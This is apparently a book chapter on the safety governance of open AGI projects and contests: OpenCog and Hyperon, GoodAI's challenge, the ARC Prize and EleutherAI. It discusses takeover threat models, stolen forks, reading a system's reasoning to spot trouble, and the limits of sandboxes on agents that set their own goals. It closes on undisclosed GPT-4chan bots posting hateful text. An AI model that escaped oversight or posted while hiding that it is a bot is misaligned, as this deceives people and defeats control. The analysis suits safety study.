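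Part of this dispute is about how likely a disaster has to be before it should stop a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI has a 50% chance of a hard takeoff. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that its values leave no room for people, and if so, a 50% chance that nobody can stop it. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. That is well below "highly likely", so Goertzel would have won the argument as he framed it. But hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-eight chance of crashing, so the institute could still have been right to want much stronger precautions even if it was wrong about the odds.

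Readers of the essay argued about whether a superhuman AGI would have its own reasons to keep people around. In *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter said that great intelligence requires empathy, because an AGI without it would lose the benefits of cooperating with humanity. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at every job can still gain by trading with someone who is worse. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, but only because she can't easily turn him into a second surgeon. The best reply was that an AGI might be able to turn people, or the land and energy they use, into something it found more productive.

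Goertzel was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. This is a worse problem for open source than the Scary Idea is, because publishing the code gives malicious people what they need, whereas it matters less who has the code if any AGI is likely to kill everyone. In the essay, Goertzel says that people must think hard about this risk and protect against it as necessary, but he doesn't say how.

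His alternative to a proof was to build weak AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity would then know much more when deciding whether to continue or pause. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it fits badly with open code, because anyone who disagreed with a decision to pause would already have a copy.

### From a software project to a network with tokens

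Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to let AI programs run and trade services on computers with many different owners. Its token is a digital coin that people can spend on the network or sell on an exchange. Token holders vote on some of the network's affairs, and those with more tokens generally have more influence.

In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The alliance's most important vote was on whether to merge the projects' tokens, not on any safety rule. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. Fetch.ai's chief executive then accused it of selling a large number of tokens meant for the community, and Ocean Protocol denied wrongdoing. The dispute was not about dangerous AI, but partners who disagree about tokens might find it even harder to agree to switch off a profitable system.

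Goertzel's newest organisation is meant to make the mission harder to abandon. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a foundation that will hold the open-source code and "irrevocable governance" of the goal of beneficial AGI, and a separate company that will do the commercial work. SingularityNET and the alliance will distribute the software. Goertzel favours this structure because he thinks that if any single faction can capture AGI, one almost certainly will. He cites OpenAI, where he thinks a nonprofit with no money and no power to enforce its mission was bound to lose control to investors, and says people shouldn't trust him with the first AGI either.

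This is a more serious answer to the problem of authority than anything in the 2012 paper, but the essay doesn't explain who will appoint the foundation's leaders or what will stop them from changing its rules. There may be little time to work this out if Goertzel is right that human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though he allows that it could easily take three or four years.

### The seven hinges

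In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, Goertzel responds to two companies that expect AI to speed up its own development. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, with ways to verify that every laboratory has stopped. OpenAI wants the United States to lead and defensive uses of AI to advance faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thinks both positions are too simple. He argues that whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. He claims that Hyperon, running on a decentralised network called ASI:Chain, is the best available answer to all seven.

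| Hinge | What it asks | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments can monitor? | No, ordinary scattered machines will do |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but people could watch it happen |
| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code but not the living network |
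| Lead-scaling | Will the large network stay ahead of small copies? | Yes, because more participants make it improve faster |
| Offence–defence | Does an early lead favour attackers or defenders? | Many defenders can respond quickly, though nobody can recall a released virus |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | A collective with constitutional limits is safer than a company or a state |

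Goertzel calls forkability "the crux", and the argument is weakest on this point. He agrees that ordinary open weights are easy to misuse, because anyone can train away a model's safeguards. He says a Hyperon network would be different because much of its intelligence would come from constant cooperation between its members. In his view, a thief who copied the software would lose that cooperation and keep falling further behind.

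Suppose he is right that the stolen copy would fall behind. In another invented example, the network's ability doubles every year, the copy's doubles every two years, and any system 16 times as capable as today's could design a catastrophic weapon. The network reaches that level after four years and the copy after eight. By then the network is 256 times as capable as today's system and 16 times as capable as the copy, but the copy can still design the weapon. The network's lead protects people only if the network can use it to stop whatever the copy does.

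Goertzel acknowledges this problem, imagining terrorists whose AGI is a tenth as intelligent as the network but good enough to design a disease that kills most of humanity. He replies that secrecy offers no robust protection either, because companies leak secrets and spies steal them. That is true, but terrorists can use open code from the first day, without waiting for a leak.

Some of the argument's other assumptions would also make forking easier. If AGI can run on ordinary computers, a stolen copy can too. If the network's reasoning is public, a thief can keep learning from its discoveries after leaving, without contributing any. A government with plenty of computers could build a private network, and Goertzel concedes that a determined state might reconstruct enough of the advantage. He proposes a technique called "cryptographic laterality" to make networks harder to copy. For the argument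 to hold, the technique would have to hide enough to make copying useless while still letting the public see enough to judge whether the system is safe.

His answer on stewardship is also still a hope. He admits that rich token holders can capture a network's votes, and that the safeguards he wants, such as giving more weight to members with good reputations, are unproven. His strongest argument is that people who can read a system's reasoning are more likely to notice trouble than people who can only watch its behaviour. But Hyperon's reasoning would have to stay readable as it became more capable, and OmegaClaw already relies on a language model, whose reasoning is much harder to inspect.

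### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project is a smaller and more modest attempt to build intelligence in the open. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes its software, Monty, which is based on a theory of how the human brain learns by sensing and moving. The developers hope others will use Monty for AI and robotics. They have no list like Goertzel and Pitt's, but they and their forum's users have debated the risks of publishing.

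In the thread *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay of the project's team argued, much like Goertzel, that no well-meaning group could keep a powerful technology to itself forever, and that open code would let more people find flaws and prepare defences. The team also publishes recordings of its research meetings well before it has working software, to give safety researchers and policymakers a head start. It holds patents on the underlying ideas but has promised not to enforce them, and hopes the patents will protect users from other companies' lawsuits.

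A member called ash answered that people had heard all this before: open face recognition had mostly helped the powerful, open voice and image tools had helped criminals, and image generators had ended people's careers. Free robot software, ash added, would do little for anyone who couldn't afford a robot. Clay accepted the point about robots and said that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job. Clay's reply is more candid than most safety statements because it doesn't present the project's weakness as a precaution.

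Another member had experience with forks. In 2013 he helped start an open-source modification for the video game Arma 3, and more than a hundred communities eventually ran their own versions. When some of their changes began to spoil the game, he put corrections into his regular updates, which most communities installed because they wanted the new features. This is roughly how Goertzel expects a network to keep its members loyal, and it worked fairly well, but a minority refused the changes. Ash replied that the stakes were completely different, because a few stubborn communities can spoil a game only for their own players, while a few stubborn owners of a dangerous AGI could harm everyone else. The thread on the Thousand Brains Project's forum has 18 replies, the last from January 2026, and the code is still open.

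## The General AI Challenge: prizes for learning agents and for avoiding a race

GoodAI, a small company in Prague, offered money to outsiders with their own designs, whereas OpenCog and the Thousand Brains Project invited the public to help with existing ones. In February 2017 GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge, which was supposed to pay out $5 million over several years. Only two rounds took place, one for programs that learn new skills by building on old ones and the other for ideas on how to keep a race to AGI from eroding safety.

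### The organiser and the terms

Marek Rosa, a programmer who had done well from video games such as Space Engineers, founded GoodAI in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. The company aimed to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI* (2016), Rosa and Feyereisl proposed a contest whose winner would receive "millions of $". The contest GoodAI launched began with a $50,000 warm-up round. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) wrote that the company would probably run the round again if nobody passed within six months. He hoped to reach general AI before the money ran out.

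Much of the technical plan came from Facebook. According to Quartz's *There's $5 million in prize money to build Facebook's vision*, two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory, Tomas Mikolov and Marco Baroni, oversaw the competition, which used their group's test platform. Microsoft gave entrants free computing time. GoodAI also had people to consult about safety from early on. Its *Team, partners and supporters* lists 20 advisers, including the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, Miles Brundage of Oxford and Irakli Beridze of the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics.

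Entrants in the learning round had to send GoodAI a paper describing their solution, plus their code if they had built an agent. One reader of Rosa's blog asked what would stop the company from announcing that nobody had won and quietly keeping the best program. A reply said that GoodAI would have no exclusive rights, that entrants could share their work however they liked, and that the company would publish the test afterwards. Olga Afanasjeva, who directed the contest, told the events company RE•WORK that winners could release their work under an open licence (RE•WORK's *General AI Challenge Launch 15 Feb 2017 Interview with GoodAI* (2017)). For later rounds, GoodAI's *Get involved* mentions options ranging from the public domain to ownership shared between winners and organisers.

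These terms were fair to entrants, who had good reason to worry about giving their work to a company. But if an entrant had submitted a dangerous program, GoodAI would have had no right to stop them from publishing it.

### What an agent had to do

GoodAI was looking for "gradual learning", the ability to learn new skills faster by using old ones. A child who can already add has a head start on multiplication. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For an agent that has already learned tasks 1 and 2:

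steps to solve task 3 after tasks 1 and 2 < steps to solve task 3 from scratch

The agent also had to remember earlier tasks. After learning task 3, it should still be able to solve task 2 about as quickly as before, which many neural networks of the time could not do. Feyereisl and colleagues admit that an agent could meet the first condition without learning gradually. For example, practice on tasks 1 and 2 might only teach it how the test works.

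At each step, the agent received one byte of data, such as a letter, and a reward of 1, 0 or −1, and it sent one byte back. It received no signal when one task ended and another began. In the simplest kind of task, the software picked a character without revealing it and rewarded the agent for sending that character.

By default, the General AI Challenge's public code required 10 correct answers in a row. An agent guessing at random among four characters had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting any given 10 questions right. Once the agent had seen enough to work out the rule, it had 50 questions to get 10 right in a row. If it failed, it could keep practising for a while, but only success on a fresh version of the task would count. After enough successes, it moved on to the next task. The early "micro-tasks" taught small skills, and the harder "mini-tasks" combined them, for example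 by asking whether a string of letters obeyed a simple grammar.

People also found the tasks hard. Frank Buss, a programmer who was new to AI, couldn't solve the simplest one until he read the code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the company's human testers had also failed the first few tasks, although at least one person had been able to solve each task.

### The secret test

Anyone could download the public set of tasks, which GoodAI called a curriculum, so a programmer could write the answers, or most of the necessary knowledge, directly into the agent. Such an agent might get a perfect score without learning anything.

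GoodAI therefore tested the agents on a secret curriculum, which it made by changing and extending the public one. For example, an agent with a built-in calculator would pass a public task that requires addition. If the secret version replaced addition with an operation the organisers had invented, the calculator would be useless and the agent would have to learn the new rule from its rewards.

GoodAI also added what it called a scrambler to encourage general solutions. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* says the scrambler would remove many human biases from the tasks, so it presumably replaced familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones. If so, teaching an agent in advance what a plus sign means would not have helped it. GoodAI acknowledged that the scrambler made the test significantly harder.

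Buss thought that keeping the tasks secret made the test partly a matter of luck. If a hidden task needed an idea that the earlier tasks had not taught, such as how to read a number, an agent could pass only if its author happened to have built that idea in. Poliak agreed that designing a good curriculum was half the problem, and promised that the secret one would advance in small steps. In March, five months before the deadline, Buss predicted that nobody would write a program that solved every task.

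Secret tests are a good way to check whether a program can do what its author claims, and GoodAI's were stricter than the checks Mindpixel or OpenCog applied to contributions, but they did not test for safety. GoodAI offered one set of prizes for the agents that finished the curriculum in the fewest steps and another for the ideas with the most promise for gradual learning at larger scale, so an agent that learned quickly and would be dangerous in the wrong hands could have won both.

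### No winner

Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, counted more than 500 registrations from 56 countries but only 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. The best agent solved just under 25% of the secret tasks, and some agents spent their entire 24 hours of computing time on the first one. GoodAI kept the $30,000 it had set aside for the best agents.

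That left the $20,000 for the best ideas. GoodAI staff read the papers without looking at the agents' scores and shortlisted six. A jury of GoodAI staff and four outsiders, including Mikolov and Yampolskiy, then voted. The jury found the top four too close to separate and none convincing enough to win, so it split the $7,000 second prize among them. The recipients were Dan Barry, a former astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer who had spent almost 150 hours of his spare time on his entry; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, a computer scientist. Ipp had the most points and also received a graphics card.

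GoodAI found the ideas harder to judge than it had expected, and it decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds. Because it planned to repeat the learning round in 2018, it published only the secret tasks that agents had solved, although entrants had been promised the whole test in the reply on Rosa's blog.

No accident came of any of this, but the agents were far too weak to cause one.

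### Paying for ways to avoid a race

The other round addressed GoodAI's fears that developers competing to build AGI first would neglect safety, and that a small group would keep the benefits for itself. *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge* (Danaylov, 2018) quotes Yampolskiy's warning that researchers in a race trade "getting it done right" for "getting it done right now".

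Imagine two companies, one two months ahead of the other, and a safety test that takes three months. If only the leader runs the test, it will finish a month behind its rival. If both run it, the leader will keep its two-month lead. The leader may be willing to run the test, but only if it can be sure that its rival will too. Most proposals for avoiding a race are attempts to provide that assurance.

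The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and offered $15,000 in prizes. Anyone could enter by sending a summary of up to two pages, with an optional longer paper of any length. Entries could be policies for immediate use, ways of analysing the problem, or roadmaps. Entrants had to let GoodAI publish their work so that others could build on it.

GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* reports 59 submissions to the round on avoiding a race, over four times as many as in the learning round, from fewer than half as many registrants. A policy paper takes less work than a learning agent and can't be tested automatically. The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria: likely impact, practicality, acceptability to the people involved, ethics, and novelty. If they simply added the points, a proposal that would achieve nothing because nobody would accept it could still score 12 out of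 15.

Six entries won prizes. Three received $3,000 each:

- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of global solutions to the AI safety problem
- Ehrik Aldana's theory of how countries might coordinate on AI, depending on the benefits and harms they expect from it
- Kesavan Athimoolam's paper on mitigating the problems of the race

The other three received $2,000 each. Gordon Worley proposed that AGI developers regulate themselves, Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers, and David Klimek offered a framework for managing the risks. (GoodAI's *Round results* lists Klimek under both amounts, but only the lower one fits the $15,000 total.)

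Self-regulation and a guild both depend on developers agreeing to restrain themselves. A guild could be powerful if its members refused to work on a reckless project and their employer couldn't replace them. Neither approach would do much about open projects such as OpenCog, whose code anyone can fork. Stuttard was a screenwriter and novelist, and the contest deserves credit for being open to someone so far outside the field.

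The judges concluded that no submission was a complete solution. GoodAI invited the entrants to publish their papers on its forum, and Yampolskiy invited them to submit to a special issue of a journal. Five of the winners discussed their ideas at a conference in Prague that August, on a panel with people from NVIDIA, the United Nations and the American defence research agency DARPA. But GoodAI named no company or government that had agreed to adopt any of the ideas, and it did not announce that it would adopt one itself. If AI companies later agreed on common safety rules, it would be almost impossible to tell whether an entry such as Worley's essay had influenced them.

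### What happened to the $5 million

GoodAI's announced cash prizes add up to $22,000, less than half of one per cent of the $5 million. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, a later summary, describes two rounds with 72 submissions in total, which matches the 13 and 59 already reported. So the repeat of the learning round apparently never took place, and neither did a planned follow-up to the race round that would have tested how robust the proposals were.

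GoodAI doesn't seem to have explained why it stopped the challenge. It was still interested in contests in 2019, when it supported the Animal-AI Olympics, in which AI agents attempted tests designed for animals. By the time VentureBeat's *AI Weekly GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge* appeared, the company was giving grants, and its spokesman, Will Millership, said that "collaboration -- and not competition" was the best way forward. GoodAI may have stopped the challenge for that reason, but the main event's failure to find a winning agent would also have been an obvious reason.

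More recently, GoodAI has been building drones. In June 2026 it finished the second prototype of Prometheus, which explores buildings and tunnels without a pilot or GPS. GoodAI's *Prometheus autonomous drone swarms no pilot no GPS no signal* suggests using the drones for search and rescue, industrial inspection, and defence and logistics in places where an enemy may be jamming signals. The company signed an open letter in 2017 urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but a drone that maps a building is not such a weapon. "This technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where," wrote GoodAI (2026), which wants to build it itself, in Europe. This reasoning is more awkward for GoodAI, because developers in a race towards AGI can justify themselves in the same way, and in 2018 the company paid people for ideas on how to avoid such a race.

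### Prizes compared with grants

The race round was a cheap way to buy ideas. GoodAI received 59 proposals for $15,000, or about $254 each, and paid only for the six it liked best. A contest can also reach people whom no funder would have thought to ask. But a good idea about safety has no effect until someone with power over AI development acts on it, and prize money gives a laboratory no reason to slow down because it goes to the person who had the idea.

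The learning round had a different problem. A prize rewards finished work, so the organiser has the most influence before paying and little afterwards. An organiser can set conditions for payment, as the later ARC Prize does by requiring open code, and could in principle also require a safety review. But an entrant who dislikes the conditions can decline the money and keep the program. If AGI is worth close to what its developers expect, $15,000 would persuade few of them to accept conditions they disliked, and even $5 million might not be enough.

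Grants give the funder more control than prizes do. GoodAI's grant programme began in August 2020 with $300,000 for research related to Badger, its own design for a system of many cooperating agents. It eventually awarded $900,000, about 41 times the contest's cash prizes. Recipients had to give GoodAI a licence to use and develop everything they produced. According to GoodAI, it paid them every six months, and they had to report twice a year and show that the work was progressing and still matched the approved proposal. GoodAI could therefore see a project going wrong and stop paying for it, which it could not do with a contest entrant. The research could still continue, because a recipient might find money elsewhere.

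The conditions on GoodAI's grants page, however, cover progress and rights, and none requires recipients to check whether their work is safe. The suggested topics include recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, and one listed research question is how to prove that a system's learning abilities can keep expanding without limit. This is close to the "hard takeoff" that the Singularity Institute had feared from OpenCog. With these grants, GoodAI had the regular reports and control over payment that its contest lacked, and it used them to make sure the research progressed.

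## The ARC Prize: prize money on condition of open code

The ARC Prize pays only entrants who make their code open, whereas GoodAI let entrants do as they liked with their programs. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the prize in June 2024. Their nonprofit offers money for programs that solve puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines. Its stated goals for the 2026 contest include "Accelerate the discovery of AGI".

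### The puzzles

Chollet published the first set of puzzles in 2019 to test for AGI, which he defines as a system that picks up new skills efficiently and solves problems nobody designed or trained it for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as counting, symmetry and what an object is, and no language or knowledge of the world.

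*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose grids contain coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes in it. By comparing the examples, a solver can work out three rules: the answer keeps only the framed area, each coloured shape goes in the hole with the same outline, and the shapes must change size to fit. A program that found only two of these rules would score nothing. Each puzzle has a different set of rules, so solving one helps little with the next.

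That puzzle comes from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that replaced the original in 2025. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, though people failed about a third of their attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that guesses a game's rules and tests each guess with a few moves. The entry saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that it can consult later in the game.

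### What entrants have to do

Entries run on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests, without internet access, so they cannot consult a commercial model such as Claude. In 2024 each entry was also limited to 12 hours on one graphics chip, about $10 worth of computing. In 2025 the limit was 12 hours on four chips for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

Nobody outside the organisation sees those 240 puzzles beforehand. Scores on half of them appear on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other half determine the winners.

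To win money, entrants must publish all their own code and methods under a licence such as CC0, which places no conditions on use, so they could not, for example, forbid military use. Other people's components need only an ordinary open-source licence. ARC Prize set the same licence condition in 2025. For the video games, the 2026 contest also had $75,000 in "milestone" prizes for entrants who published their code before the contest ended.

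### Entries, scores and payments

The figures for the first two years come from the organisers' reports, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from a news article, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
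| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Best prize-winning score | 53.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% and 72.56% |
| Prize money paid | up to $125,000 | about $135,000 | nearly $1 million |

The drop in 2025 came from the harder puzzles. The 2024 winner's program scored only 2.5% on them.

In each of the first two years, the organisers also offered a Grand Prize for reaching 85%, worth $600,000 and then $700,000, but nobody won it. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* instead offered $150,000 for reaching 85% and a separate Grand Prize of $275,000 for the best written account of a solution. Four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had the top score of 91.25% and won roughly $450,000 in all. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first Grand Prize.

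Progress on the video games was faster. The best agent in a small trial contest in 2025 scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. When the full test appeared in March 2026, every leading commercial model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Three months later, the startup Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, using software that anyone can now download. No one has yet won the $700,000 for a perfect score.

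Tufa Labs' score is slightly above the 70.3% that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra got in ARC Prize's standard setup, but below Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The contest entries had an advantage in this comparison because people had built them for these games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

### How the publication rule worked

A team called MindsAI had the highest score in 2024, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its program and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. The organisers did not say why MindsAI refused. MindsAI gave up little money, since all the prizes for high scores that year came to $50,000. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that such sums would not persuade venture-funded startups to share their work.

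MindsAI pioneered the use of test-time training on these puzzles. This method briefly retrains a language model on each puzzle's examples before the model answers. MindsAI kept its code private, but other teams heard about the method, its main idea, and wrote their own versions. One of these teams, the ARChitects, published its version. In 2025 MindsAI came third, published its solution and received $5,000.

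The organisers have made it harder to compete without publishing code. In 2024, a team could see its score on the deciding puzzles before deciding whether to share its code. Since 2025, entrants have had to publish before seeing that score. The 2026 rules also remove anyone in line for a prize who does not publish. Some strong entries may still have stayed private. The company Giotto.ai is first, with 27.08%, on an ARC Prize list of 2025 high scores, which appears to be interim because the eventual winner is missing. Giotto.ai was not among the paid winners, and ARC Prize doesn't seem to have explained why.

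Entrants have built on one another's work. The 2025 winner, NVARC, extended the ARChitects' program from the year before. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger then combined NVARC's program with one of their own that costs very little to run, and reached 31.53%. In the first milestone round, the second- and third-placed teams both started from a template from the organisers. ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to begin was to copy a template or a winning entry and improve it.

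The Hutter Prize took longer to require open code. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, set it up in 2006 to reward programs that compress an extract of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, and Hutter considers such prediction closely related to intelligence. The contest needs no secret test. The text is public, but entrants gain nothing by hiding it inside the decompression program, because the program's size counts towards the total. Winners could at first keep their source code private. Since 2017 they have had to publish it under a free licence, because the organisers feared that the ideas in earlier entries would be lost. The public has 30 days to check the result and comment before a winner is paid.

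### Checks against cheating and overfitting

ARC Prize's organisers have worked hard to make the scores meaningful. They worry mainly about overfitting, where a program becomes good at one test without getting better at solving new puzzles.

The contests up to 2024 all used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave a little information about the puzzles. If a team changed how its program handled symmetrical shapes and its score rose by a point, the team learned that at least one hidden puzzle probably involved symmetry. Many of the puzzles could also be solved by brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly in this way.

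For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers wrote puzzles that were harder to solve by brute force and tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. They compared the puzzles they kept to make sure no single program would solve two of them. They also split the hidden puzzles into two groups of 120, one for the leaderboard and one for deciding the prizes, so that the thousands of leaderboard scores would give no direct information about the second group. AI companies are among the foundation's donors, but ARC Prize says sponsors get no privileged access to either group.

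Some overfitting still occurs. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. They could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much it had helped.

### Checks for danger

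The contest seems to have no comparable check on whether a published method could be dangerous. ARC Prize's technical team reviews entries, and its overview of the 2026 rules requires open code, results that others can reproduce, and an offline run through Kaggle. Neither the overview nor the pages for the two puzzle contests mention assessing whether a method could help someone do harm, or allowing a reviewer to delay publication. Kaggle's more detailed rules may contain such a check.

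A late check would be useless because entrants publish before they receive their official final scores. By the time the organisers confirm that a method is unusually powerful, anybody may have copied it. The leaderboard would have given the organisers a good idea of the method's power beforehand, but the published rules do not require them to act on it.

The offline sandbox is meant to stop programs from looking up answers or leaking the hidden puzzles. Its value as a safety measure is limited, because it would confine a misbehaving agent only for the few hours of the test. Afterwards, anyone can run the same agent with internet access.

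ARC-AGI-3 also rewards some abilities that would make an agent harder to control. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists exploration, modelling, planning and "goal-setting", which means deciding what to aim for without instructions. In their 2025 report, the organisers said the new test would also require "alignment", which they didn't define, but the contest's list leaves it out. The omission hardly matters in a small video game, where the worst an agent can do is lose, but it would matter a great deal if an agent with access to someone's files set goals its user didn't want.

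### The argument over compulsory openness

The organisers require openness mainly because most leading AI companies have stopped publishing their research. In their view, progress towards AGI stalled between 2020 and early 2024 while those companies built bigger versions of the same systems. They think AGI needs new ideas, and that researchers will find them sooner if winners have to share their code. Goertzel also wanted open code, but he let developers decide what to contribute, whereas the ARC Prize pays them to publish.

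The main objection is the one OpenCog faced, that a real advance towards AGI would go to everyone at once, including people who would misuse it. The contest's limit on computing power makes this worse. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on the original puzzles at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, which very few people could afford. Two years later, four teams passed 85% on the harder set with four graphics chips and 12 hours. Better open models explain much of this improvement. But high cost is one of the few limits on who can use a dangerous method, and the contest rewards people for removing it.

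The entries published so far have probably added little danger. They solve grid puzzles and play simple games, and much of their ability comes from language models that were already public. Frieder's entry, for example, uses a version of the open model Qwen, which a criminal could download on its own. MindsAI's experience also suggests that one team's secrecy doesn't delay others for long.

This defence depends on the winning methods staying narrow, but the organisers hope they will not. In 2024 they wrote that whoever eventually builds AGI is already thinking about their puzzles. In January 2026 they still described machines adaptable enough to produce revolutionary ideas as "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, according to Faisal, they were comparing the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests with those behind the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They hope to release their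 next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and it is supposed to require genuinely new ideas. A method that won such a contest could be useful far beyond it.

A safety review would not be hard to add. In 2026, entrants for the Grand Prize had a week after the deadline to publish their work, and the results came out about a month after the deadline. A few experts could read the leading entries in private during that week, and the organisers could still pay an entrant whose method seemed too dangerous to release. Under the present rules, an entrant who worries that their method is too dangerous to release must publish it anyway or give up the money.

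## EleutherAI, BigScience and LAION: volunteers who release models and datasets

The ARC Prize pays people to publish, but many volunteers release AI models and datasets without pay and decide for themselves what is safe to share. Three groups did some of the best-known volunteer work between 2020 and 2024. EleutherAI trained language models and publicly argued that releasing them would do more good than harm. BigScience trained a much larger model, BLOOM, and released it under a licence that forbade certain uses. LAION published links to billions of images and relied on automatic filters to exclude illegal ones.

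### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, a language model available only through its developer, OpenAI. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership, where anyone could join the server and read almost every discussion. Volunteers with an idea recruited others and then asked for a share of the group's computing power. Some later projects have trained models on their volunteers' own machines, but EleutherAI did not have to, because Google and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it much of its hardware.

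The volunteers assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and then trained a series of models on it. GPT-J, which they released in June 2021, had 6 billion parameters (another name for weights) and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

Some of the work was rather casual. EleutherAI recalled that two smaller models sat on hard drives for months while the volunteers worked on bigger ones, and that they "really didn't think people would care that much". GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022. EleutherAI continued training it because it was still improving, and learned from a DeepMind paper a few months later that, by luck, they had trained it on about the ideal amount of text for a model of that size.

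The group had considered the dangers, though, and its essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* gave three reasons for going ahead. The first was that safety researchers without much money need large models to study, and should study them before models become truly dangerous. The second was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened as soon as OpenAI published its paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by scaling up a known design. EleutherAI expected a tiny share of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. The third was that society was already vulnerable to online manipulation and needed real defences. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text", and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop.

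The argument that bad actors could build a model like GPT-3 anyway is strongest for governments and rich criminals, and weaker for everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers could build such a model in their free time, just about anyone could, but its volunteers were unusually skilled and had free use of expensive hardware. A malicious person with an ordinary computer could not have trained GPT-J, but could download it after its release in June 2021.

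EleutherAI said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with one quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might do. The group probably didn't mean this as an exact threshold, but it named no lower one and described no test that a model would have to pass. Size has also turned out to be a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is smaller than GPT-3 and far more capable.

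Phang and colleagues acknowledge that working in public created another problem. EleutherAI could think hard before releasing a model, but it could not examine every conversation on an open server as carefully. It relied on members to judge what they should keep to themselves.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J on posts from a political message board on the website 4chan. Many of the board's users are openly racist, antisemitic or misogynist, and the model learned to write like them. Kilcher then had bots post its output on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient reports that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours.

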